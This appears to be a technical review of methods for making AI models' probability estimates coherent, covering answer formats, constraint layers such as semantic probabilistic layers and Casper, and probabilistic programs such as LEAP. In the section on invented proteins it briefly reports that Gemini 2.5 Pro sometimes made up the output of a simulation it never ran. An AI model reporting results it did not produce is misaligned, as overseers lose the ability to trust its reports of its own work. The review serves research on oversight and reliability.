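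There are ways to avoid this, but they reduce accuracy. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option removed the dependence on the list almost completely. However, picking the option with the highest probability of "yes" was right 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's multiple-choice answer, and the separate probabilities need not sum to 1. Kev-4B, an open model, scores each option independently and then normalises the scores, so its odds are stable and its probabilities sum to 1. But on close cases, its accuracy fell from 75% to 58% as unrelated options lengthened the list from 2 to 255, while Jev's fell from 73% to 63%.

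Fixed scores also give the wrong result when two options mean the same thing. If a user adds a reworded copy of a wrong answer, the correct answer should keep its probability and the two versions should share the rest. Jev's average credence in the correct answer fell only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.640. With fixed scores, it would have dropped to about 0.49.

Reordering the same options can also change a model's answer. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested eight models of Jev's type, and all of them changed some of their answers. A designer can prevent this by using an architecture in which the order of the options cannot affect the answer, such as the one described in *Narrow Decision Models* (2026).

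Probabilities that add up to 1 can also mislead when the list of answers leaves out the right one. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) compared Jev's answers with known true distributions. Jev's errors were consistent with some probability belonging to a third answer, "I don't know", which the format didn't allow. Estimating that share raised the median score on multiple-choice answers from 0.771 to 0.978.

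### Answer counting, and why certainty looks coherent

When Matta and colleagues tested their 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the counted shares summed to exactly 1 on every question, as shares of a total always do. The model's stated confidences summed to about 6, and the sum of its probabilities for "True" differed from 1 by 4.1 on average, because it rated many rival answers to the same question as nearly certain.

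Answer counting did much worse across questions. In 31% of cases, it assigned higher confidence to a two-step question than to its second step alone. The format doesn't prevent this, because each question gets its own batch of sixteen answers.

Not all of these cases are incoherent. Suppose the full question asks who is mayor of the city where a certain novelist was born. If the model wrongly believes the city is Lyon, and knows who the mayor of Lyon is, it will be confident in its answer. If the second question names the true birthplace, Nantes, and the model doesn't know that city's mayor, its confidence should fall. A single joint distribution fits all these credences, and the model is just wrong about the birthplace. Chance also accounts for some cases, because a share near one half estimated from sixteen samples has a standard error of about 0.125.

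Rewording a question is a cleaner test, because two wordings of one question must get the same credence. In nine other models, the average spread in counted confidence across rewordings of one fact ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. In six models, the spread grew when the number of samples rose from 4 to 16, whereas chance variation would have shrunk. Counting therefore guarantees that the shares for one prompt are consistent with each other, but a slightly different prompt can produce very different shares.

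The stated confidences rarely broke the two-step rule, mainly because nearly all of them were close to 1. A model that always states a confidence of 1 passes most of the tests. Its confidence in the full question is no higher than in the second step, 1 × 1 = 1 satisfies the product rule, and a reworded question gets 1 again. It fails only the test that adds up its confidences in rival answers, because they total more than 1. The stated confidences were also nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they ranked the right answer higher 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 83% for counting.

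Qwen's written probabilities in the study by Li and colleagues show a milder form of the same effect. About 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05, which sum to 1. Qwen missed the negation rule by more than 0.1 in 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev, but its misses were larger. A system that always gave a single label 1/3 and the other two together 2/3 would also pass all of Li and colleagues' tests.

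### One conversation or several?

If a model's answers to related questions are inconsistent with each other, one remedy is to ask the questions together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* compared this with asking them separately, using forecasts of political, economic and technological events. It used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three consistency rules, which covered negation, rewording and series of six nested events. The researchers asked each question in a fresh chat, then repeated the questions in a single conversation where earlier answers stayed visible.

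In separate chats, more than half of the scenarios were open to a sure loss for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. In a single conversation, the share of scenarios open to a sure loss fell to 10% for Gemini and to one in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The test counted any violation, however small, so random variation between answers accounts for some of the high rates in separate chats, but it doesn't explain why the rates fell so far in a single conversation.

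The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across separate chats. The rules are simple. When a model has just written 0.35 for an event, that number is in its context, and it only has to subtract it from 1 to give 0.65 for the negation.

Coherent answers within one conversation don't show that the model had a settled credence before the conversation began. In separate chats, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would do neither. Each question was worded as it would be at the start of a longer conversation. If Gemini answered one question there and subtracted to answer the other, it would put the risk at 35% or 12%, depending on which came first. Both conversations would be coherent, but their estimates would differ by 23 percentage points.

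Other results also suggest that coherence improves because the model can see its other answers. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about an event and its complement in one query, its stock forecasts became more coherent. When they paired events with a looser logical connection, the forecasts became less coherent, so adding a second question isn't enough. Jev gains no coherence from shared requests because it answers the questions in parallel, so no answer can take account of another. Its negation error was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent the ten questions separately or together, and Rajput and colleagues found that up to 128 other questions in the same request left its answers essentially unchanged.

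Still, a model that sees every question at once may do something better than subtracting. Given all fourteen events about a stock's return, it could first choose probabilities for the four basic ranges and then add them to get the rest. That would be a real joint distribution, even if the model built it only to answer these questions. Andrews and Sarkar take their result as a sign that models can forecast more coherently when something prompts them to reason across events. They also stress that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs.

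An overseer who needs one usable set of numbers should therefore ask for them together, but should not treat their agreement as evidence that they are correct. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that several estimates from one generation depend on one another, unlike estimates a person makes on separate occasions.

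## How do constraint layers make a network's outputs coherent?

Unlike an answer format, a constraint layer can make a network's credences in different statements obey rules written in advance, such as "every cat is an animal". The network has to score all the statements together, so constraint layers suit image classifiers and similar systems better than chat models.

### Removing what the rule forbids

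Suppose a network processes a photo and assigns a credence of 0.7 to "there is a cat" and 0.6 to "there is an animal". These credences are incoherent, because a photo can't contain a cat without containing an animal. The constraint layer treats the two statements as independent and multiplies their probabilities to score every combination of true and false. For example, the combination in which both are true gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The layer then sets the score for a cat without an animal to zero and divides the other three scores by their total, 0.72.

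| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, animal | 0.42 | 0.583 |
| Cat, no animal | 0.28 | 0 |
| No cat, animal | 0.18 | 0.250 |
| No cat, no animal | 0.12 | 0.167 |

The credence in a cat is now 0.583, and the credence in an animal is 0.583 + 0.250 = 0.833. They are coherent because both come from the joint distribution in the last column, as does any other probability involving the two statements. In probability terms, the layer conditions the network's distribution on the rule being true.

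Projection, the usual method of repair, would instead move the credences to the nearest coherent pair, 0.65 and 0.65. This changes the numbers less, but it oddly rules out a dog on its own. If a cat and an animal are equally likely, the probability of an animal without a cat is zero.

The layer also changes pairs that are already coherent, which a projection would leave alone. It turns 0.5 for "cat" and 0.8 for "animal" into 0.444 and 0.889, because multiplying the original numbers gives a probability of 0.1 to a cat that isn't an animal. This does no harm if the network trains with the layer in place, since it can learn which inputs produce the right outputs. To output 0.5 and 0.8, for example, it would feed the layer 0.625 and 0.6. But attaching the layer to a finished network will distort some answers that were already coherent.

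### Adding up the worlds without listing them

Two statements have four combinations, but a hundred statements have about 10³⁰, far too many to list. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, designed a layer that avoids the list. For an input $x$ and a combination $y$ of true and false labels, it computes

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, c(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\, c(x,y)$$

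Here $q$ is the probability the network gives to the combination, and $c$ is 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't. $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed combinations, which was 0.72 for the cat.

Computing $Z$ is the difficult part. The layer represents both $q$ and $c$ as circuits, which are graphs of additions and multiplications. A circuit can need fewer operations than a direct sum because a sum of products equals a product of sums when the factors concern different statements. For twenty independent statements, a direct sum has about a million terms, but the same total is a product of twenty sums with two terms each.

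This shortcut works throughout a circuit if every multiplication combines parts about different statements and every addition combines parts about the same statements. Computing the total then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, as *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) explains. The circuits for $q$ and $c$ must also divide the statements into groups in the same way, so that their product is a circuit with the same properties.

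Standard software compiles the rules into a circuit. Ahmed and colleagues use the example rules "cat implies animal" and "dog implies animal". One branch of the resulting circuit covers photos with a cat, a dog or both, where "animal" must be true. The other covers photos with neither, where "animal" can be true or false. Together, the two branches allow five of the eight combinations of labels. Such circuits are often compact in practice, but in the worst case they grow exponentially with the length of the rules.

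The simplest $q$ treats the labels as independent, as in the cat example. A weighted mixture of several independent distributions can also represent two labels that tend to occur together. Another version of the layer uses only the rule circuit, and the network sets the weights on the circuit's branches. Forbidden combinations have zero probability whatever the weights, because no branch leads to them.

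### A hard layer compared with a penalty

Designers can also use the rules as a penalty during training. The semantic loss is $-\ln Z$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rules. For the credences of 0.7 and 0.6, it is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. The designer multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary training objective. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) builds both a penalty and a hard layer from one circuit, but only the hard layer guarantees that the trained network's outputs satisfy the rules.

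Ahmed and colleagues compared the two in 2022 on the small networks of the time. In the path task, a network had to find the shortest route between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with a third of its links missing. In the sushi task, it was given a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict how they would rank another four. In the Warcraft task, it was given a 12 × 12 map from the video game and had to mark the easiest route across it. The table gives the percentage of answers that were completely correct and the percentage that obeyed the rules.

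| Task | Measure | No rules | Semantic loss | Semantic loss with entropy term | Hard layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Correct | 5.6 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 37.6 |
| Path | Obeys rules | 7.0 | 75.2 | 91.6 | 100 |
| Sushi | Correct | 1.0 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
| Sushi | Obeys rules | 2.7 | 69.8 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Warcraft | Correct | 55.0 | 59.4 | not tested | 78.2 |
| Warcraft | Obeys rules | 56.9 | 61.2 | not tested | 100 |

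The penalty helped a lot on the two small tasks and very little on the Warcraft maps. The hard layer got more answers entirely right on all three tasks, but it didn't always get more individual labels right. On the Warcraft maps, it got 96.3% of the labels right, compared with 97.7% for the network without rules. A network that scores each square separately can get nearly every square right and still leave a gap in the route.

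Some of the hard layer's advantage probably comes from its richer distribution over the labels and not from the rules. Ahmed and colleagues also compared it with an earlier layer on twelve classification tasks with hierarchies of up to 4,130 labels. Neither layer ever broke a rule, so obeying the rules can't explain the difference in their results. The new layer had more completely correct answers on eleven tasks and did about equally well on the twelfth. On images of microalgae, for example, the share of completely correct answers was 58.7%, up from 48.2% with the earlier layer.

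All these scores grade the network's top answer. They don't tell us whether the probabilities behind it were well calibrated.

### Rules about continuous quantities

A rule may also constrain a continuous quantity, such as the position of a car that must stay on the road. There are then infinitely many possible worlds, so the sum $Z$ becomes an integral over the allowed region, which is generally very hard to compute exactly. Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues made this computation manageable for regions with straight edges by using polynomials as the network's probability densities (*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, 2025).

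In one dimension, suppose a car can be anywhere between 0 and 1 except between 0.4 and 0.6, where there is an obstacle. If the network gives a density of $\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 y$ at position $y$, the integral over the allowed positions is $0.8\lambda_0 + 0.4\lambda_1$. The numbers 0.8 and 0.4 depend only on where the obstacle is, so the system can compute them once, before training, and only needs to fill in $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ for each new input. In more dimensions, software first cuts the allowed region into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the amount of computation grows with the number of pieces and dimensions.

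The layer gives exactly zero probability to the forbidden region, and every probability about the position comes from the same distribution. Kurscheidt and colleagues applied it to movements in drone footage from Stanford, after marking buildings and other obstacles by hand. They argue that a penalty would not be enough for uses such as driving, where even a 0.001% chance of breaking a rule can be too much.

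### Casper guarantees valid answers, not coherent credences

Exact layers can become too slow on large problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer that still guarantees valid answers on such problems. Casper takes the questions in a fixed order and works out which options the rules still allow for each one, given the answers it has already chosen. If the network's top option is allowed, Casper leaves the probabilities alone. Otherwise, it shifts probability to the best allowed option until that option is just ahead of the others.

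In an example from the paper, the rules require a shape to be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2. Casper raises yellow to 0.405 and lowers the 0.5 to 0.395, so the top answer is now yellow and satisfies the rules. But the two forbidden colours still have a total probability of 0.595, whereas a semantic probabilistic layer would give yellow a probability of 1.

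Casper therefore doesn't make credences coherent. It would not change the credences of 0.7 in a cat and 0.6 in an animal, because both are above one half, so both top answers are "yes", which obeys the rule. Konathala and colleagues define compliance in terms of top answers and don't claim more than that. The guarantee is useful to someone who needs a valid route or a legal chess move, but an overseer should not read Casper's numbers as credences.

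With Casper, every route the network predicted on Warcraft maps was valid, but many were not optimal. On 12 × 12 maps, an ordinary network found the optimal route 59.7% of the time and any valid route 62.5% of the time. With Casper, the figures were 78.7% and 100%. On 30 × 30 maps, Casper raised the share of optimal routes from 5.1% to 12.1% and the share of valid routes from 6.4% to 100%, so about seven in eight of its routes were valid but not optimal.

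Almost all of the improvement came from correcting the finished answers. Attaching Casper to a network trained without it gave 78.3% on the smaller maps. A network that trained with Casper and then ran without it did no better than the ordinary network, so it had not learned the rules in training.

The table shows how many seconds each method takes for one pass through the training data, on a task in which the system adds up handwritten digits. A dash means the method exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example. CTSketch is an approximate method that doesn't guarantee valid answers.

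| Digits to add | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 4.1 | – | – | – | – |
| CTSketch | 0.6 | 4.2 | 14.9 | 60.9 | 239.2 |
| Casper | 1.5 | 5.9 | 17.5 | 62.3 | 240.3 |

The semantic probabilistic layer also ran out of time on the 12 × 12 maps, although Ahmed and colleagues had used it on maps of that size four years earlier. This is probably because Konathala and colleagues described the routes differently. Compiling rules about which squares belong to a path was too slow for Casper, so they described each route as a sequence of steps that may revisit a square, and removed the loops afterwards. They used the same description for the older layer. Its failure shows that it works poorly with that description, not that it can't handle maps of this size.

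Casper's speed also depends on how the rules are written. For the 30 × 30 maps, the first version of the rules took 32 hours to compile. Leaving out squares that a route could not have reached by a given step cut this to 16 minutes. For Sudoku, compiling the rules for the whole board was impractical, so the researchers applied them to each row, column and box separately. With one of the two solvers they tried, Casper raised the share of correctly completed boards to 66%, compared with 25% for the best approximate method.

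### What independent outputs cannot express

Many systems use the rules only as a penalty and treat the network's outputs as independent. This discourages uncertainty, even when it is justified. In the cat example, the penalty is zero only if the probability of "cat, no animal" is zero:

$$P(\text{cat}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{animal})\bigr) = 0$$

The network must therefore be certain that there is no cat or certain that there is an animal. Coherent credences of 0.5 in a cat and 0.8 in an animal get a penalty of 0.105, slightly more than the 0.100 for incoherent credences of 0.10 and 0.05. So the semantic loss does not measure incoherence when the outputs are independent.

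Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that independent outputs minimise the semantic loss only when the network is certain about enough statements to guarantee that the rule holds, whatever the others turn out to be. Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. A network that can't distinguish which lamp is lit should remain uncertain, but minimising the loss drives the probability of one lamp being on to zero. The choice of lamp is arbitrary, so it will sometimes be wrong. They also proved that the solutions that minimise the loss often form disconnected sets, which makes training harder.

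A hard layer reduces the problem. If the network gives each of the two lamps a 0.5 probability of being on, removing "both on" leaves three combinations with a probability of a third each, so the system stays uncertain. But labels that no rule connects, directly or through other labels, remain independent. Suppose an unclear photo might show a rainy street. The probabilities of "umbrella" and "wet road" should then depend on each other, but the simplest version of the layer can't represent that. A mixture of distributions can, which is one reason Ahmed and colleagues included it.

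### Right answers from wrong concepts

In some systems, a network recognises concepts, rules derive an answer from them, and the training data label only the answer. The network can then learn the wrong concepts and still answer correctly, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights. The rules require the car to stop for either, so it always stops when it should, and its accuracy doesn't reveal the mistake.

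In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict whether two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, were different, without giving it labels for the individual digits. In all 20 training runs, the network learned to answer almost perfectly. But in 11 of them, it classified every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, and it was just as confident in those runs as in the others.

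Swapping the digits never changes whether they differ, so the training data can't rule out a swap. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts in general to such symmetries in the rules.

The network should be uncertain when there is such a tie. Given two different digits, it should assign a probability of 0.5 to each of "0 then 1" and "1 then 0". Independent outputs can't express this, because if each digit has a 0.5 chance of being a 1, the two digits also have a 0.5 chance of matching. Van Krieken and colleagues built a network that scores the four pairs directly and trained it to spread probability evenly over the pairs that fit the answer. Its average calibration error on the digits fell from 55 percentage points to under 7, and it still answered almost perfectly.

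Researchers disagree about how much harm independence does in practice. Faronius and Dos Martires argued that it does little in typical tasks. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the task behind that argument has no shortcut, because one of its answers occurs only when both digits are 1, so the network can learn from it what a 1 looks like. Their own results give some support to both sides. On that task, a network with independent outputs identified 99.9% of the digits correctly, while the best network trained to spread its probability identified 88.8%. No method in their comparison did best on both tasks, so a designer would need to know whether a task has a shortcut before choosing a method.

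Labelling some of the concepts works better. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that one labelled image of each digit is enough to break the tie. But a designer must either suspect the shortcut or label every concept as a precaution. A coherence test would not reveal the shortcut, because in the swapped runs the network's credences about the digits and its answer all fit a single joint distribution. An overseer who asked the driving system whether it saw a pedestrian would get a reply that was coherent and confident but wrong.

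### Someone has to write the rules

Every layer described here needs its rules written in advance in a formal language. A mistake in the rules affects a hard layer more than a penalty. Suppose a shop's image classifier labels toy cats as cats, and its designer adds a rule that every cat is an animal. A hard layer could never label a photo "cat" without also labelling it "animal", however clearly the photo showed a toy. A penalty would only push the network away from that answer during training. If the rules contradict each other, no combination of labels is allowed, and a hard layer can't give an answer.

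Language models can help write the logical formulas that constraint layers use. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, asked them to turn written descriptions into formulas, then used the formulas in both a semantic probabilistic layer and a semantic loss. Strong models often wrote formulas similar to those of human experts, though the quality depended on how detailed the description was. Errors in a formula sometimes made little difference to the final predictions, provided the formula was valid in form.

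Even so, the researchers gave the language models a complete list of the statements that the rules could mention, with their meanings. Such a list is easy to write for a traffic light or a Sudoku, but nobody can write one for a general-purpose model, because its users may ask about any statement and no one has written down most of the logical links between those statements.

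## What do probabilistic programs guarantee, and what can still go wrong?

A probabilistic program describes how a set of facts could have come about, with a random choice at each uncertain step. Unlike a constraint layer, which needs rules about which facts can occur together, the program fixes the probability of every possible world, so exact answers computed from it never contradict each other. The answers can still all be wrong, because nothing guarantees that the program's description is accurate.

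### Two routes to the same answer

In *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026) explain that a probabilistic program is an ordinary program with two extra instructions. One draws a value at random, and the other, "observe", rules out every run that conflicts with something we know.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and then a source reports that it is true. The source is careful with probability 0.7, in which case its reports are right 90% of the time. Otherwise it is careless, and its reports are right 60% of the time. In plain words, the program is:

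```
claim   = true with probability 0.2
careful = true with probability 0.7
right   = true with probability 0.9 if careful, otherwise 0.6
report  = claim if right, otherwise the opposite of claim
observe: report is true
```

Four combinations of claim and source type are compatible with the report. For each one, we multiply the probabilities of the choices that lead to it, then divide by the sum of the four products, 0.314.

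| Claim | Source | Product | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Careful | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.126 | 0.401 |
| True | Careless | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036 | 0.115 |
| False | Careful | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056 | 0.178 |
| False | Careless | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096 | 0.306 |

The first two rows give the claim a probability of 0.52. Averaging over the source's type gives the same result. Given the report, the source is careful with probability 0.58, in which case the claim has a probability of 0.692. If the source is careless, the claim's probability is 0.273. The average is 0.58 × 0.692 + 0.42 × 0.273 ≈ 0.52.

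The second route is easy to get wrong. The report lowers the probability that the source is careful from 0.7 to 0.58, because a careful source would seldom support a claim that is probably false. Someone who kept the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would get 0.57. A language model that answers each question separately can make this mistake, and Potash's test checks for such gaps. The program can't make it, because it adds up the same rows of the same table on both routes.

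### A copied report

Now suppose a second source of the same kind also supports the claim. If the program treats the two reports as independent, the claim's probability rises to 0.82. But if the second source copied the first, its report adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.52.

Each of these programs defines a joint distribution, so each is coherent. We can't use a coherence test to choose between them, because they differ in what they assume about the sources. A programmer who doesn't know whether the second source copied can add that to the program as another random choice. With a 50% chance of copying, the answer is 0.62.

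### What sampling weakens

Possible worlds soon become too numerous to list, so software usually estimates the answer by running the program many times. Of 1,000 runs of the program above, about 314 would produce a supporting report, and the claim would be true in about 162 of those. The resulting estimate of 0.52 has a standard error of about 0.03.

If every answer comes from the same 314 runs, the answers are slightly inaccurate but still coherent, because the runs form a joint distribution. If the software makes new runs for each question, coherence fails, and the probabilities of the claim and its negation could add up to 1.04, for example. More runs reduce this error but don't remove it.

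Simple counting also works poorly when the observed facts are very unlikely, because it throws away almost every run. One alternative is to keep a small set of hypotheses and revise it as evidence arrives, but then the answer can depend on the order of the evidence. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer in any order because it multiplies the same likelihoods.

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, built a system of this type to model how people learn. Each hypothesis is a sentence paired with a Python program. A language model proposes hypotheses, and the system weights them by how well they fit the examples, with a preference for short descriptions. In one task, the system received numbers from an unknown category, such as 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39. Both the system and human subjects tended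 to stick with "numbers around 30" when 31 came early, but favoured multiples of three when it came near the end. Cutting the system from 70 hypotheses to 20 reproduced the stronger order effect seen in distracted people.

The authors count this as a success because they wanted to match human behaviour, but an overseer would not want a system's credences to depend on the order in which it read the evidence. On 250 puzzles about rules for transforming lists, their system matched average human accuracy better with 5 proposed hypotheses than an earlier system did with 500,000. They didn't test whether its probabilities were calibrated.

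### How language models supply the program

Wong, Grand and colleagues set out the basic approach in 2023, in *From Word Models to World Models*. A language model translates each sentence of a description into code in Church, a probabilistic programming language. Ordinary software then computes the answers from the assumptions the language model wrote into the code.

A language model can also do just part of the work. Many systems use a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The source example is a small network in which the report depends on the claim and the source's type. In *BIRD* (2024), the language model suggests relevant factors and makes coarse judgments about them, which the system uses to set the network's numbers. The resulting probabilities outperformed the language model's plain ones by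 30% on direct estimation tasks.

Getting the arrows right is harder in large networks. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared networks drawn by language models with standard reference networks, counting the arrows that were missing, extra or reversed. Its method made no errors on Asia, a network with eight variables. On Insurance, which has 27 variables and 52 arrows, it made 35.6 errors on average, the fewest of any method that used only a language model. The perfect score on Asia may be partly due to memorization, since the network appears in many textbooks and tutorials.

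Instead of trusting one program, Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, generates many and averages their answers:

$$P(z \mid x) \approx \sum_n w_n\,P(z \mid x, m_n), \qquad w_n = \frac{P(x \mid m_n)}{\sum_k P(x \mid m_k)}$$

Here $z$ is what the user wants to predict, $x$ is the data and $m_n$ is the $n$th program. Each program's weight $w_n$ is proportional to the probability that program assigned to the data. A weighted average of joint distributions is a joint distribution, so the combined answers are coherent as long as the software computes them all with the same programs and weights.

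In one of Domke's examples, a user has recorded the weather for 22 days and wants to know if it will rain tomorrow. It rained on 8 of the days, including the last three, and the weather matched the previous day's in 17 of 21 cases. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 1,024 programs, of which 960 worked. Many treated the days as independent and put the probability of rain near 0.36, while others put it near 0.67. The simple average was 0.573. The weighted average was 0.793, because nearly all the weight went to a single program that modelled dependence over several days.

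Generating 1,024 programs took 10 to 15 minutes on one GPU, and the software then had to fit each one to the data. On a harder problem, about the density of gold along a rod, only 0.4% to 1.2% of the programs worked. The weighting also assumes that at least one of the programs is adequate, as *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) points out. If they all ignore the possibility that one source copied another, averaging them won't account for it.

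*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) proposes networks whose numbers come from many publishers. For example, a home-security system detects someone carrying a box at the gate at 22:04 and must decide whether the person is a courier or a burglar. The police supply the local burglary rate, a delivery company supplies its usual hours, and the household's records show whether it is expecting a parcel. Shared rules state that a courier is not a burglar and that both are visitors. If the household cancels its order, only one of the supplied numbers changes, and the system recalculates its probabilities. The paper reports no experiments, and Soru acknowledges that exact computation may be intractable and that language models' probabilities change with the model and the wording.

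Some probabilistic programs don't describe the world. Garg and colleagues take ordinary code written by a language model and replace some of its digits and operators with random choices, using the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives. Asked for code that adds the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime, a model might write "0 + 2". Redrawing the first digit can give the correct "2 + 2" without another call to the model. The method raised accuracy by up to 7% on tests of mathematics and coding. But the probabilities only show how likely the model was to write each digit or operator, so an overseer can't read them as credences about the problem.

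### Are the program's answers better than the model's own?

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, giving a language model the same evidence in two ways. In the plain version, the model read everything at once and stated a forecast. In LEAP, the model read each piece of evidence separately and chose verbal labels for how strongly it supported each outcome. Software converted the labels into likelihoods, and a fixed formula combined these with a prior. LEAP also groups evidence from a common source and keeps one item per group, so the copied report counts only once.

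The table shows the results on a subset of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was right.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Tokens per question | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | 0.269 | 0.184 | 5,733 | 6.2 |
| Plain forecast with LEAP's prior, average of two | 0.250 | 0.147 | 11,753 | 9.8 |
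| LEAP, reading each item once | 0.222 | 0.122 | 5,869 | 7.3 |
| Full LEAP, with repeated readings | 0.206 | 0.088 | 11,508 | 10.4 |

Full LEAP doubled the plain forecast's token use, but an increase of about 2% was enough to get most of the improvement. Without the grouping step, LEAP's calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.158. The gains were less consistent across all the questions. LEAP improved the Brier score for three of five models, made almost no difference for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and slightly worsened it for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 0.231 to 0.237.

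By contrast, Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that explicitly applying Bayes' theorem gave less accurate forecasts than letting an agent revise its own probabilities. Murphy's agent searches the web in steps, keeps notes on the evidence for and against, and revises its probability after each step. For the explicit method, Murphy replayed the same search results on 80 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical each result would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. Bayes' theorem then combined the ratings. The best version of this method had a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the agent's own forecasts and 0.136 for the starting prior alone.

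The explicit method did this badly even though Murphy adjusted it to suit these questions, multiplying the strength of every piece of evidence by the same discount. In the best version the discount was 0.35, so each piece counted for about a third of its rated strength. When Gemini rated each result without seeing the earlier ones, the best discount was 0.05 or less, and the forecasts were barely better than the prior.

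Murphy explains that multiplying likelihoods over-counts evidence when the pieces depend on one another. Discounting all the evidence equally is a crude remedy. In the example of the two reports, halving the strength of both gives 0.52, which is exactly right if the second is a copy but too low if they are independent, when the answer should be 0.82. LEAP's grouping can treat the two cases differently, which may be one reason it did better than the method it was compared with. That method was probably also weaker because it read all the evidence in a single pass and kept no running notes.

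Programs have a clearer advantage when the user specifies the whole problem and only the computation is hard. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested this with invented proteins. The prompt gave every probability needed to work out a protein's class from laboratory results. On simple versions, models that reasoned before answering came close to the exact probabilities without writing code. The hard versions had no closed-form solution. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose simulation as the method but couldn't run one, and sometimes made up the output. When it could execute Python, it wrote a working simulation and classified the proteins about as well as an exact Bayesian method. Because a model can report results from a simulation it never ran, an overseer should check that the program was actually executed.

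### Coherent answers from a wrong program

Language models often write programs that run without errors but don't fit the data. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, asked nine models to write 45 programs each from neutral descriptions of statistical problems. Depending on the model, 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 47% (GPT-4o-mini) of the programs that ran were statistically wrong, and ordinary software tests caught none of the mistakes. Typical mistakes were assuming that extreme values are rarer than they are, or that counts vary less than they do.

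Simulation-based calibration, a check of internal consistency, detected only 5% of the errors in a set of 200 faulty programs. It draws a hidden value from the program's own prior, generates artificial data from that value, and tests whether the program's inferences about the value are calibrated. A wrong program passes because the artificial data come from its own wrong assumptions. Comparing the programs' predictions with real data worked much better. Combined with checks on the sampling, it detected 62% of the errors without access to a correct program, and 78% when software also searched a small library of standard models for a better fit.

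These comparisons also helped models repair their programs. Seven of the more capable models fixed 84% of their faulty programs when they saw how the predictions failed, 46% with no feedback, and only 36% when they learned that the programs had passed the software tests.

Even a comparison with real data can fail to reveal an omitted variable. Xu and colleagues note that two programs can make identical predictions while assuming different causes. For Potash's question about batteries, a program that left out the production line would give the same wrong answer as DeepSeek, and all its other answers about charging and capacity would be consistent with that answer. Checks against data are also of little use for one-off events, such as which firm will win a particular contract.

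The program's numbers may also be wrong. If the claim's prior is 0.4 instead of 0.2, one supporting report raises the claim's probability to 0.74 instead of 0.52. LEAP was fairly robust to errors in the strength of the evidence. Its Brier score stayed below 0.22 when Chen and colleagues halved or doubled that strength. But without a prior, its score was 0.281, worse than the plain forecast.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) shows how much a program's stated certainty depends on the prior. Their system tries to recover a hidden function from examples of inputs and outputs. A language model proposes candidate functions, and the system asks for the output that would best distinguish between them. It stops when one group of equivalent functions has more than half the probability. The system was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than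 the language model alone. Chan and Cotterell proved that the final probability equals the chance of being right if inference is exact and the hidden functions occur as often as the prior implies. In their experiments, the language model's prior was miscalibrated, which limited the system's accuracy.

### A different program on each run

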